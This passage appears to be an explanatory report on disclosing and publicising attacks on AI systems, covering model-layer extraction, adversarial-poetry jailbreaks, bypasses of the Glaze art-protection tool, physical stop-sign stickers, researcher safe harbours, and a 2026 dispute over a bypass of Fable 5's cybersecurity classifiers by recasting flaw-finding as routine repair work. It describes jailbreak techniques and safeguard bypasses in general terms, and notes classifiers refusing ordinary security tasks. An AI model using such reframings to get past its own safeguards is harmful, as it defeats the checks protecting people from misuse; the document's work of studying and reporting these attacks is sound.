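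In a later attack, the flaw was in the interface, and the developers could fix it properly. A language model's last layer turns a list of, say, 2,048 internal numbers into a score for each of many thousands of possible next words. The lists of scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, however many someone collects, and counting those ways reveals the length of the internal list, called the model's width. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200.

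The researchers who extracted layers from OpenAI's models got the company's approval first, confirmed with it that the method worked, and then deleted the data. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable and several others where a variant might work. They also reported in their paper that OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The abstract gives the widths of the two older models, 1,024 and 2,048, but not that of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

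Carlini writes that OpenAI had a fix in place before publication. He still wanted to publish, because the attack follows from simple facts about linear algebra and the next person to find it might exploit it quietly. Someone else found it and published the week after his team.

This disclosure went unusually smoothly, and the team's connections may have helped. Nine of the 14 researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they probably had little trouble finding the right person to tell. Longpre and colleagues report that companies varied dramatically in how likely they were to respond to a disclosure at all, and that researchers without connections might get no reply when they applied for access.

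Carlini also describes a poisoning attack that developers could fix only one dataset at a time. Some image datasets consist of links to pictures on other people's websites, and some of those domains have expired. An attacker could buy expired domains for under $100 and serve altered pictures to anyone who later trained a model on the dataset. His team warned the datasets' owners, who added integrity checks before the paper came out. He published because no single owner could fix poisoning in general, and other people collecting data needed to know about it.

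### The poems that stayed secret

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues in Rome reported an attack that affected models from nine developers and had no obvious patch (*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*). They rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent each one once to 25 models. Their 20 handwritten poems drew unsafe answers 62% of the time. When they had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, the average success rate rose from 8% to 43%.

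The paper does not mention telling the developers, but the researchers told journalists that they had. Euronews (2025) reported that the researchers had contacted all the companies before publication and provided the full dataset. Only Anthropic had replied, to say that it was reviewing the study. The Guardian reported that the researchers had offered the data, so it is unclear how many companies received the poems. In *AI chatbots can be wooed into crimes with poetry*, an article for The Verge, Hart adds that the researchers had also informed the police, as the nature of some of the material required. He reports that the companies that replied did not seem very concerned. His article gives no date for the warning, so readers can't tell whether the companies had three months to respond or a few days.

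The group published none of the harmful poems, and the paper includes a harmless one about a baker's oven instead. Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, told Hart that the information was too dangerous to make public, but also that writing such poems was something "that almost everybody can do". If so, withholding 20 examples stops few attackers, because the paper's title already reveals the idea. But Prandi also said that some poetic structures work far better than others, and he wouldn't say which, so withholding the poems could make those structures harder to find.

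Secrecy also made the result hard to check. Bisconti and colleagues scored the answers with open models so that outsiders could audit the scoring, but outsiders can't rerun the main experiment without the poems. They can't exactly reproduce the automatic conversion either, because the model that did it received five of the secret poems as style examples. The researchers call the 20 poems "curated", and without seeing them nobody else can judge how much the selection raised the 62%.

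Readers can still compare the paper's text with its tables, and the two don't always agree. The text says that Anthropic's Claude models gave unsafe answers to 45–55% of the handwritten poems, but the figures in the table are 10%, 35% and 45% for the three models. The text also says that verse bypassed the safeguards of every model tested, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers less often when requests were converted to verse (0.6%) than when the same requests were in prose (2.3%). These discrepancies don't undermine the large increases for other developers' models, but they show why outside checking would have been useful.

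Some of the researchers belong to DexAI, an AI company. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025) cited the critic David Gerard's view that papers of this sort are marketing. An independent test would have been a good answer to that charge, even without full publication. The group could have given the poems to two or three outside teams to run on the same models, and those teams could have published only the success rates.

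### The dispute over Glaze

Most of these attacks put a company's service at risk, but an attack on Glaze puts at risk artists who cannot patch anything. Glaze, a free tool from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, adds a faint pattern to a picture before the artist posts it, so that an image generator trained on the picture learns the artist's style badly. The pattern is an adversarial perturbation, used here to protect people from a model. By June 2023 artists had downloaded the tool more than 740,000 times, according to *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced it.

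*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2025; first posted in June 2024) concluded that Glaze and similar tools give "a false sense of security". Ordinary image processing, such as upscaling, was enough to defeat the protection. People compared imitations trained on protected pictures with imitations trained on unprotected ones, so a success rate of 50% would mean that the protection made no difference. The best single method reached a median of 40% across artists, compared with the maximum of 10% claimed in the original evaluation of Glaze. The method worked about as well against contemporary artists with little work in the model's training data (43.5%) as against historical ones (42.2%).

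Carlini, a co-author, wrote *Why I attack* after Zhao criticised him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. He says Zhao thinks he doesn't care about improving security. He replies that Glaze can't be patched, in the same sense that a broken cipher can't. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can download protected pictures, wait for an attack to appear and then train on them, and a new version of Glaze doesn't help pictures that are already online. If artists post 1,000 protected pictures a day, delaying publication by 90 days adds 90,000 pictures whose protection the researchers know is broken. His team sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but did not wait for a fix.

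*Glaze* reports that the tool's developers told artists it was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it. The paper also acknowledges that an imitator could use an artist's older, unprotected work. The developers explain on the Glaze website that they released the tool anyway because laws and regulations can take years and might come too late to save artists' livelihoods. On this view, a defence is worth having even if it works only for a while or stops only some imitators.

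Glaze's makers also dispute how well the attacks work. After an earlier attack called IMPRESS, Shan, Wu and colleagues ran the attackers' code and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). They first tested the 2024 attack with their own version of the upscaling method. When the attackers shared their code, Glaze's makers acknowledged on their website that it produced better images. They also wrote that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists, and that version 2.1, which they built using what they had learned from the attack, protects better than earlier versions.

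For pictures already online, publishing the attack can only hurt, because it tells imitators about a method they might not have found. The harm may be small, since the method uses standard tools and others were already looking for a bypass. *We tested Glaze art cloaking* describes an earlier apparent bypass by Spawning, a company with its own scheme for opting pictures out of AI training. Spawning shared its findings with Glaze's makers.

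Publishing an attack helps protect pictures that are not yet online if artists act on the news. Carlini calls early publication "strictly better", but this assumes that some artists will post less once they know, and it ignores the imitators who learn from the paper. Artists who have to show work online to find customers may have no alternative, and weak protection may still be better than none. Even so, artists can decide better if they know that an attack exists than if they have only heard that one might appear some day. That favours early publication, and a short delay would have helped only if a much stronger version of the protection had been nearly ready.

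### Findings that stay private

Developers also attack their own models, and they choose what to publish. Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that no leading company provided reproducible evaluations of how well its safeguards worked, and that outsiders could not reproduce most reports of internal testing. In June 2026, Willison noted on his weblog that Anthropic had classified a jailbreak that triggered a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". People who haven't seen an attack can't judge whether "narrow" is a fair description, so when findings stay private, the public has to rely on the developer's account.

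Outside researchers may also keep quiet because they fear losing access. In early 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that this report describes, including jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist who showed that its image generator reproduced existing works. The suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

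Researchers also risk lawsuits. In the United States, a company can sue someone for unauthorised access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or for getting around technical protections under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Longpre and colleagues note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

The group based its account of the consequences on informal conversations among its members and their colleagues. Some researchers shared results only with close contacts. Others chose milder attacks, for instance on text instead of disturbing images, because they were unsure how companies would react. Much of the work focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and test without risking an account suspension. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, the conversations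 left out anyone whom the rules had deterred completely, so the problem may be larger than it appeared to them. The conversations also don't show how common suspensions were.

### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues propose two promises AI companies could make to researchers. A company offering a legal safe harbour would not sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. A company offering a technical safe harbour would not suspend such a researcher's account, or would restore it after an appeal. Both would cover every kind of output the company's usage policy prohibits, not just traditional security flaws such as break-ins to user accounts.

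Criminals could claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well, because a court can examine afterwards whether someone reported the flaw promptly, kept it confidential and left other people's data alone. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company must decide whether to block an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse under their access keys. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Companies could instead offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review.

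A company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal law. Asking a model for certain images is illegal in some places, even as a test. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But its definition covers work on security flaws, and much jailbreak research is about other harmful output. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, to create safe harbours of their own.

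By March 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had taken part of this step. They paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and some offered legal protection to the people who found them. But Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher couldn't rely on the protection in a dispute. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the safe harbour's scope ambiguous.

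These promises protect the person who reports a flaw, but they don't oblige the company to answer or to fix anything. A safe harbour would not have made more companies reply to the group that tested the poems, or saved the group from contacting nine developers separately. Official bodies keep public records of such findings. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, gives the 62% success rate in a summary marked as AI-generated. An entry like that can alert a government to a weakness, but a developer needs the prompts to reproduce the failure and test a fix.

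## What changes when an attack result reaches the press, the public or a government?

Specialists expect every machine-learning system to fail under some attack, so they ask what is new about each attack result. People outside the field usually assume that a product on sale works as described, so the same result may suggest to them that the system is useless or dangerous. If somebody jailbreaks a chatbot a week after its release, a security researcher will want to know how many tries it took and what the chatbot then did, while a government minister may conclude that its safeguards no longer work.

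The threat model is usually the first detail lost as news of an attack spreads, because it takes a paragraph to explain and a headline has room only for the target and the failure. Newspapers left it out when they applied the findings from the attack on KataGo to ChatGPT. Without it, readers can't tell whether the attack threatens them.

### The altered stop sign

Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They report in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that a road-sign classifier then gave the wrong label they had chosen for every image taken in the laboratory and for 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. That label was a 45 mph speed limit, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

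A pattern computed for one photograph may stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. The researchers therefore computed a single pattern for a whole set X of stop-sign photographs taken in different conditions. In simplified form, they solved

minimise over δ the average of L(θ, x + M · δ, y*) for x in X

Here y* is the label the attacker wants, and M is a mask that equals 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else. A low average loss means the classifier classifies most of the photographs as speed limit signs.

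The vehicle in the field test recorded the video, and the 84.8% measures a classifier's mistakes. To claim that stickers make self-driving cars run stop signs, someone would also have to show that a car's software misreads the sign in a full street scene and keeps misreading it as the car approaches, and that the car then fails to brake.

Specialists were already arguing about whether such attacks would work on the road. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) appeared in the same month as the stop-sign paper. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Jiajun Lu's group claimed, based on experiments, that physical attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view, but other researchers, including the stop-sign group, soon demonstrated attacks that worked despite such changes.

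Lu's group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A detector has to find the sign in the scene as well as label it, and self-driving cars use detectors more often than plain classifiers. The stickers did not fool the detectors. The stop-sign group had commented on the draft and shared its data, so both groups were discussing the same signs.

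By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had fooled two standard detectors with altered video and physical objects (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). They needed large changes to the image and called the existence of such examples surprising. In five months, members of the same group had gone from telling readers not to worry to publishing a working attack. The October title is still accurate because it includes the word "currently", but the July title reassured readers about attacks that nobody had tried yet.

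It took longer to learn whether such attacks worked on cars already on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs and no access to the system's internals. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of certain systems, but they didn't carry over to others, and overall success rates were much lower than academic tests had suggested.

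The 2024 paper identifies one likely reason, a common design it calls spatial memorisation. Once the system has recognised a sign, it remembers that there is a sign at that place. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures of a stop sign as the car approaches, and an attack hides the sign in each picture with a probability of 95%. A test that counts pictures would give a success rate of 95%. If one recognition is enough for the system to remember the sign, the attack works only when all 30 pictures fail. If the pictures are independent, the chance of that is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The same memory would help an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, since a single mistaken picture might be enough. (These numbers are invented, and real pictures taken a moment apart are not independent.)

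A car that misses a sign may still stop for other reasons, such as traffic ahead. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) therefore examines how hiding an object from the detector affects the whole driving system.

An accurate news report in 2017 could have said that stickers fooled one kind of sign classifier in video from a moving car, and that nobody knew whether any car on sale was vulnerable. The later papers partly answered the question about cars on sale, and the statement about stickers remained correct.

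### Citing failures as limits

People can also use a failure to make a technology look weaker than it is. Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher, called this underclaiming in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that researchers, often in reaction to hype, had made misleading or false claims about what the best language systems couldn't do. For example, a paper shows that a system fails, better systems replace it, and later papers still cite the failure as a limit of the technology. Researchers may also cite low scores on a test without mentioning that it contains only questions that an earlier system got wrong.

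Selection of this kind can greatly change a score. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and researchers keep the 100 it got wrong as a "hard" test. The system scores 0% on that test by construction. If a second system also answers 900 of the original questions correctly but shares only 60 of the first system's mistakes, it scores 40% on the hard test. A reader who sees only the 40% would think the second system is usually wrong, even though it answered 90% of the original questions correctly. Adversarial attacks select even more strongly, because the attacker searches for the failures.

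Bowman thought that underclaiming would damage the credibility researchers need when they warn about harms from existing systems. He also thought it would leave people less prepared for more capable systems. Both concerns seem justified. An official who has read for years that language models can't do something, and then watches one do it, has less reason to trust the next warning.

Companies that sell AI systems have a strong incentive to describe old failures as solved. If researchers became reluctant to report failures, the public would hear mostly from those companies. For example, designers of language-model defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, and it took published attacks to correct them.

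Old failures sometimes persist. KataGo remained vulnerable to ring attacks even after its developer trained it on such positions. When a result is old, researchers therefore have a reason to repeat the attack on a current system, which usually takes much less work than inventing it did. Bowman objects to citing the old result as though someone had already repeated the attack. This objection is not a reason to keep quiet about failures, and stating which system was tested would also make a seller's claims easier to check.

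A developer can also create hype by emphasising how dangerous its own system is. Any failure of that system's safeguards then sounds alarming, however small. The AI company Anthropic had this problem in June 2026.

### How a private report took two models offline

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos, a model that it said was too good at hacking to release to the public. On 9 June it released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests.

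Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon found that the model would identify flaws in software if they presented the task as routine repair work. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. The government therefore heard about the bypass within days of the release, without the delay that coordinated disclosure normally gives a developer.

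On Friday 12 June, at 1 p.m. Washington time, the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said the caller cited a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model without US permission, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

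The government's letter gave no specifics, but officials and advisers soon offered reasons. The next day, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought that any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious.

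In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) adds that officials had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

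The bypass may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China.

### What Anthropic and the security experts replied

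Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company described the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, and warned that recalling models over narrow ones would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

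Specialists would expect to hear this, but it did not persuade officials. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, while many AI security experts said no known technique could provide them.

Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and wrote that nobody could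 meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

Security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, published an open letter on Sunday 14 June. They addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that Anthropic's most capable models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. Defense One (2026) reports that they also asked for open rule-making with industry and academia and transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems.

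The letter had over 40 signatures by that evening and about 100 by the next day. The number is weaker evidence about the bypass than it looks because, as Moussouris acknowledged, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their general experience with AI models let them judge whether other models find software flaws, but not exactly what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

Some outside experts took a middle position. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, William Wright, who runs the security company Closed Door Security and did not sign, said the government's reaction suggested that the worries about jailbreaks were real. He still thought an abrupt ban was the wrong response.

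On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter that day, Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. They also report that OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, under government pressure.

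Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Even a classifier that is rarely wrong can flag far more harmless requests than malicious ones. If 100 of every 100,000 coding requests are malicious, a classifier that flags 99 of them and 2% of the rest will also flag 1,998 harmless requests, so about 95% of the requests it flags are harmless. (These rates are hypothetical, as Anthropic has not given the real ones.) In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the flagging of more harmless requests was exactly the damage she had predicted. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants.

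### Was it a jailbreak?

The two sides were arguing about whether the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard and whether doing so had unlocked anything dangerous. The word "jailbreak" covers both questions, so it was easy to answer one and appear to have answered the other.

| Who | Did it get past a safeguard? | Did it unlock a dangerous ability? |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | Yes | Yes, Mythos's hacking abilities |
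| Anthropic | Yes, narrowly | No, only routine defensive work |
| Moussouris | No, the requests were defensive | No |

*The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary that relies on Moussouris's reading, also concludes that there was no jailbreak. But by her own account, Fable 5 refused one request and then did closely related work when the researchers asked differently, which fits the usual definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the researchers had found a way to bypass its safeguards.

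It is harder to settle whether the result was dangerous. Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it considered probably harmless, as a safety margin, so someone could get past them and reach only work blocked as a precaution. This is plausible, and users had complained since launch that Fable 5 refused ordinary security tasks. But the developer decides what belongs in the margin, so outsiders can check the explanation only if they know what the company had put in it before the attack.

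In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that result is right, anyone who wanted the code on the night of 12 June could have used a model that was still available.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon wasn't claiming to have made Fable 5 find every flaw in a huge program such as the Linux kernel. But *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same technique to look for weaknesses.

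The tests show that what the Amazon researchers demonstrated was not unique to Fable 5, but they don't rule out that the technique could achieve more. Weak and strong models would both find easy flaws, so finding them doesn't show whether a bypass unlocks only routine work or everything the model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account describes no test on tasks that Mythos can do and weaker models can't. Such a test would have been much more informative than another opinion about terminology.

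The government seems to have judged the risk by what the underlying model could do at its most dangerous. An official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. Most of the security experts judged the risk by what the bypass had produced. The government's approach makes sense for a short pause to investigate, since a narrow bypass may lead to a wider one. It is a weaker justification for an 18-day suspension that also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders.

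### Interests and private evidence

Almost everyone who described the bypass had something at stake. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet and makes its warning more credible. Anthropic had just reached a valuation of $965 billion and filed to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in making the bypass look minor. It also chose the outside expert who read the report. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but her company sells help with managing software flaws. Many signatories of the letter use AI models for security work and had just lost two of the best.

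Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Sacks denied that this was connected to the export controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stricter AI rules, said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration viewed an expert whom Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", though that has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

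Anthropic's earlier warnings made its position harder to explain. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out the irony that Anthropic had spent months stressing how dangerous and superior its Mythos models were, and now had to argue that existing models could do similar things. Both claims can be true, because the warnings were about everything Mythos can do, while the later argument was about a few flaws in Amazon's report. But someone who had heard only the warnings could reasonably take that argument for an excuse.

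Amazon's report and the National Security Agency's assessment, which could have settled these disputes, stayed private, so the details changed as outlets repeated them. Axios reported that at least five other companies had called officials about Fable 5. Fox Business wrote that the five companies had themselves found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities.

A suspicion about China also changed from one report to the next. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The next day, Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited the same outlet for a more specific suspicion, that such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House had not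 raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass. Readers can't tell which version is right without seeing the underlying evidence.

### What a public statement should include

A careful statement about an attack result gives the date of the test and names the exact system tested, rather than a broad category such as "AI" or "self-driving cars". It describes the conditions, such as whether the attacker needed the model's internals or whether the test used a complete product. It also says how many attempts or how much money, computing time or skilled labour the attack took. Readers can then distinguish an attack that anyone could repeat at home from one that took a research team several months.

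A statement about an attack should describe its severity separately from its success rate, because an attack that works only once in a thousand tries may still be disastrous. The statement should also explain what is new. Specialists already knew that altered images could fool classifiers, and the new result for the stop sign was that the stickers kept working as the camera moved.

Comparable systems need testing too. If they share the flaw, withdrawing the attacked product will mostly move attackers to another one, and readers will wrongly think that the withdrawn product's maker was unusually careless. If nobody has tested them, whoever announces the result should say so. A reassuring announcement needs the same detail, as the July 2017 paper on road signs shows.

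Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. With a shared scale, officials and Anthropic could have discussed something more precise than whether the bypass was "serious".

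The first criterion could mislead the public, though, because it gives a low score to anything that other available models can also do. If ten models share a dangerous flaw, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what attackers already have, so each jailbreak could score low while the overall risk is high. The score would also fall as other models became more capable, even if the jailbreak did as much harm as before. The score is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but a government also needs to know the total risk. The companies drafting the scale would also benefit from low scores, which is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring.

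A statement about Fable 5 based on the published accounts could have read as follows. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to find software flaws after it had refused a more direct request. The flaws were already known or deliberately planted, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The developer says eight other models could write the same code, but no independent test of this is public. There is also no public test of whether the technique works for attacks that only the Mythos models can carry out.

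That statement is about a hundred words long and contains nothing that would help an attacker. The government and Anthropic could already have agreed on most of it on 12 June, but not on the comparison with the eight other models, which Anthropic published on 30 June.

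## Is there too much attack research?

AI security researchers seem to publish more about attacks than about defences, but how much more depends on which papers one counts. In a May 2026 position paper, Zhang argues that the field rewards people more for finding weaknesses than for fixing them. Zhang asks for better incentives to work on defences, not for fewer attack papers or equal numbers of both kinds. Some attack researchers complain instead that too many attacks repeat known results. AI agents can now do part of that repetitive work.

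### What the citation counts show

Zhang took 16 review papers on AI security and privacy, written for leading security conferences, and sorted the papers they cite by main contribution. After Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution, 1,162 papers remained, with 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also counted attack and defence papers in 21 other surveys, and the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 across the 15 for which Zhang calculated it.

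Among the papers cited in the 16 reviews, the ratio varies a great deal with where they appeared:

| Venue | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security venues (189 attack papers, 90 defence papers) | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| AI venues (332 attack papers, 297 defence papers) | 1.12 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
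| CVPR, a computer-vision conference | 4.64 |

The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) therefore publish slightly more work on defences than on attacks. Zhang concludes that the imbalance depends partly on what each research community values.

The counts depend heavily on which reviews exist, because a review of attacks mostly cites attacks. The review of black-box attacks by Suya's group cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If each paper counts once for every review that cites it, the 16 reviews contain 787 attack citations and 563 defence citations, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Without the black-box review the ratio falls to 1.10, and without the certified-robustness review it rises to 1.92.

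The contrast between venues may have the same cause. Researchers who work on certified robustness probably publish mostly at AI conferences. If 100 of that review's 162 defence papers came from AI venues and no other review cited them, excluding those 100 papers would raise the AI ratio from 1.12 to 1.69 (332/197).

The average of 2.15 for the other surveys exaggerates the imbalance, because averaging ratios gives too much weight to the numerator. If one survey cites 20 attacks and 10 defences, and another cites 10 attacks and 20 defences, their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, even though the totals are equal. Zhang's 15 surveys list 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers in total, a ratio of 1.68 to 1. The average also omits a survey on machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), which lists 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it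 lowers the combined ratio to 1.45.

Attack papers still outnumber defence papers in all of these totals, so the imbalance in the reviews is probably real. But Zhang's claim is about incentives, which bibliographies can't show. Suppose researchers submit 200 attack papers and 100 defence papers to a conference that accepts a fifth of each. The conference will publish twice as many attack papers as defence papers, even though its reviewers have no preference. Testing the claim would require the acceptance rates for both kinds of paper. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how reviews present the field, not everything the field produces.

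### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang thinks novelty is easier to show for an attack. A researcher can find a new weakness or apply a known technique to a new target, and every new language model is a new target. This fits research on jailbreaks, where small variations on known attacks keep appearing.

It fits research on image classifiers less well. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically don't regard breaking one defence as a research contribution. Published attacks on image defences tend to identify a failure that many defences share, and the papers Carlini and colleagues cite broke between eight and thirteen defences each. A defence paper needs only one new defence, so attacks on image classifiers may be harder to publish than defences.

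Another of Zhang's explanations is that defences face a stricter standard, because a defence has to stop every permitted attack, while an attack needs to succeed only once. A defence should also keep the system accurate and fast, and some defences make a system more robust but weaken its privacy.

Reviewers have not applied this strict standard consistently. The thirteen defences that Tramèr's group broke in 2020 had all passed review at leading conferences. Many defences faced it only after publication, when somebody attacked them. The risk of a later attack could still discourage people from working on defences, because it can discredit a defence paper, while a successful attack remains a valid result about the system it broke.

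Some recent defence papers include much more demanding tests. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection for AI agents. Its designers tested it with adaptive attacks, which succeeded 6.56% of the time when the agent ran on Gemini and 9.84% when it ran on Llama. To check whether their attack had stopped too early, they raised its limit on Gemini from 200 queries to 500. The success rate did not increase, though an outside attacker might do better.

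Zhang also suggests that companies keep their defences private while academics publish attacks on them. As evidence, Zhang cites a review of model theft whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove there are none. If there are many, the literature makes defence look scarcer than it is, which weakens the case that the field neglects it.

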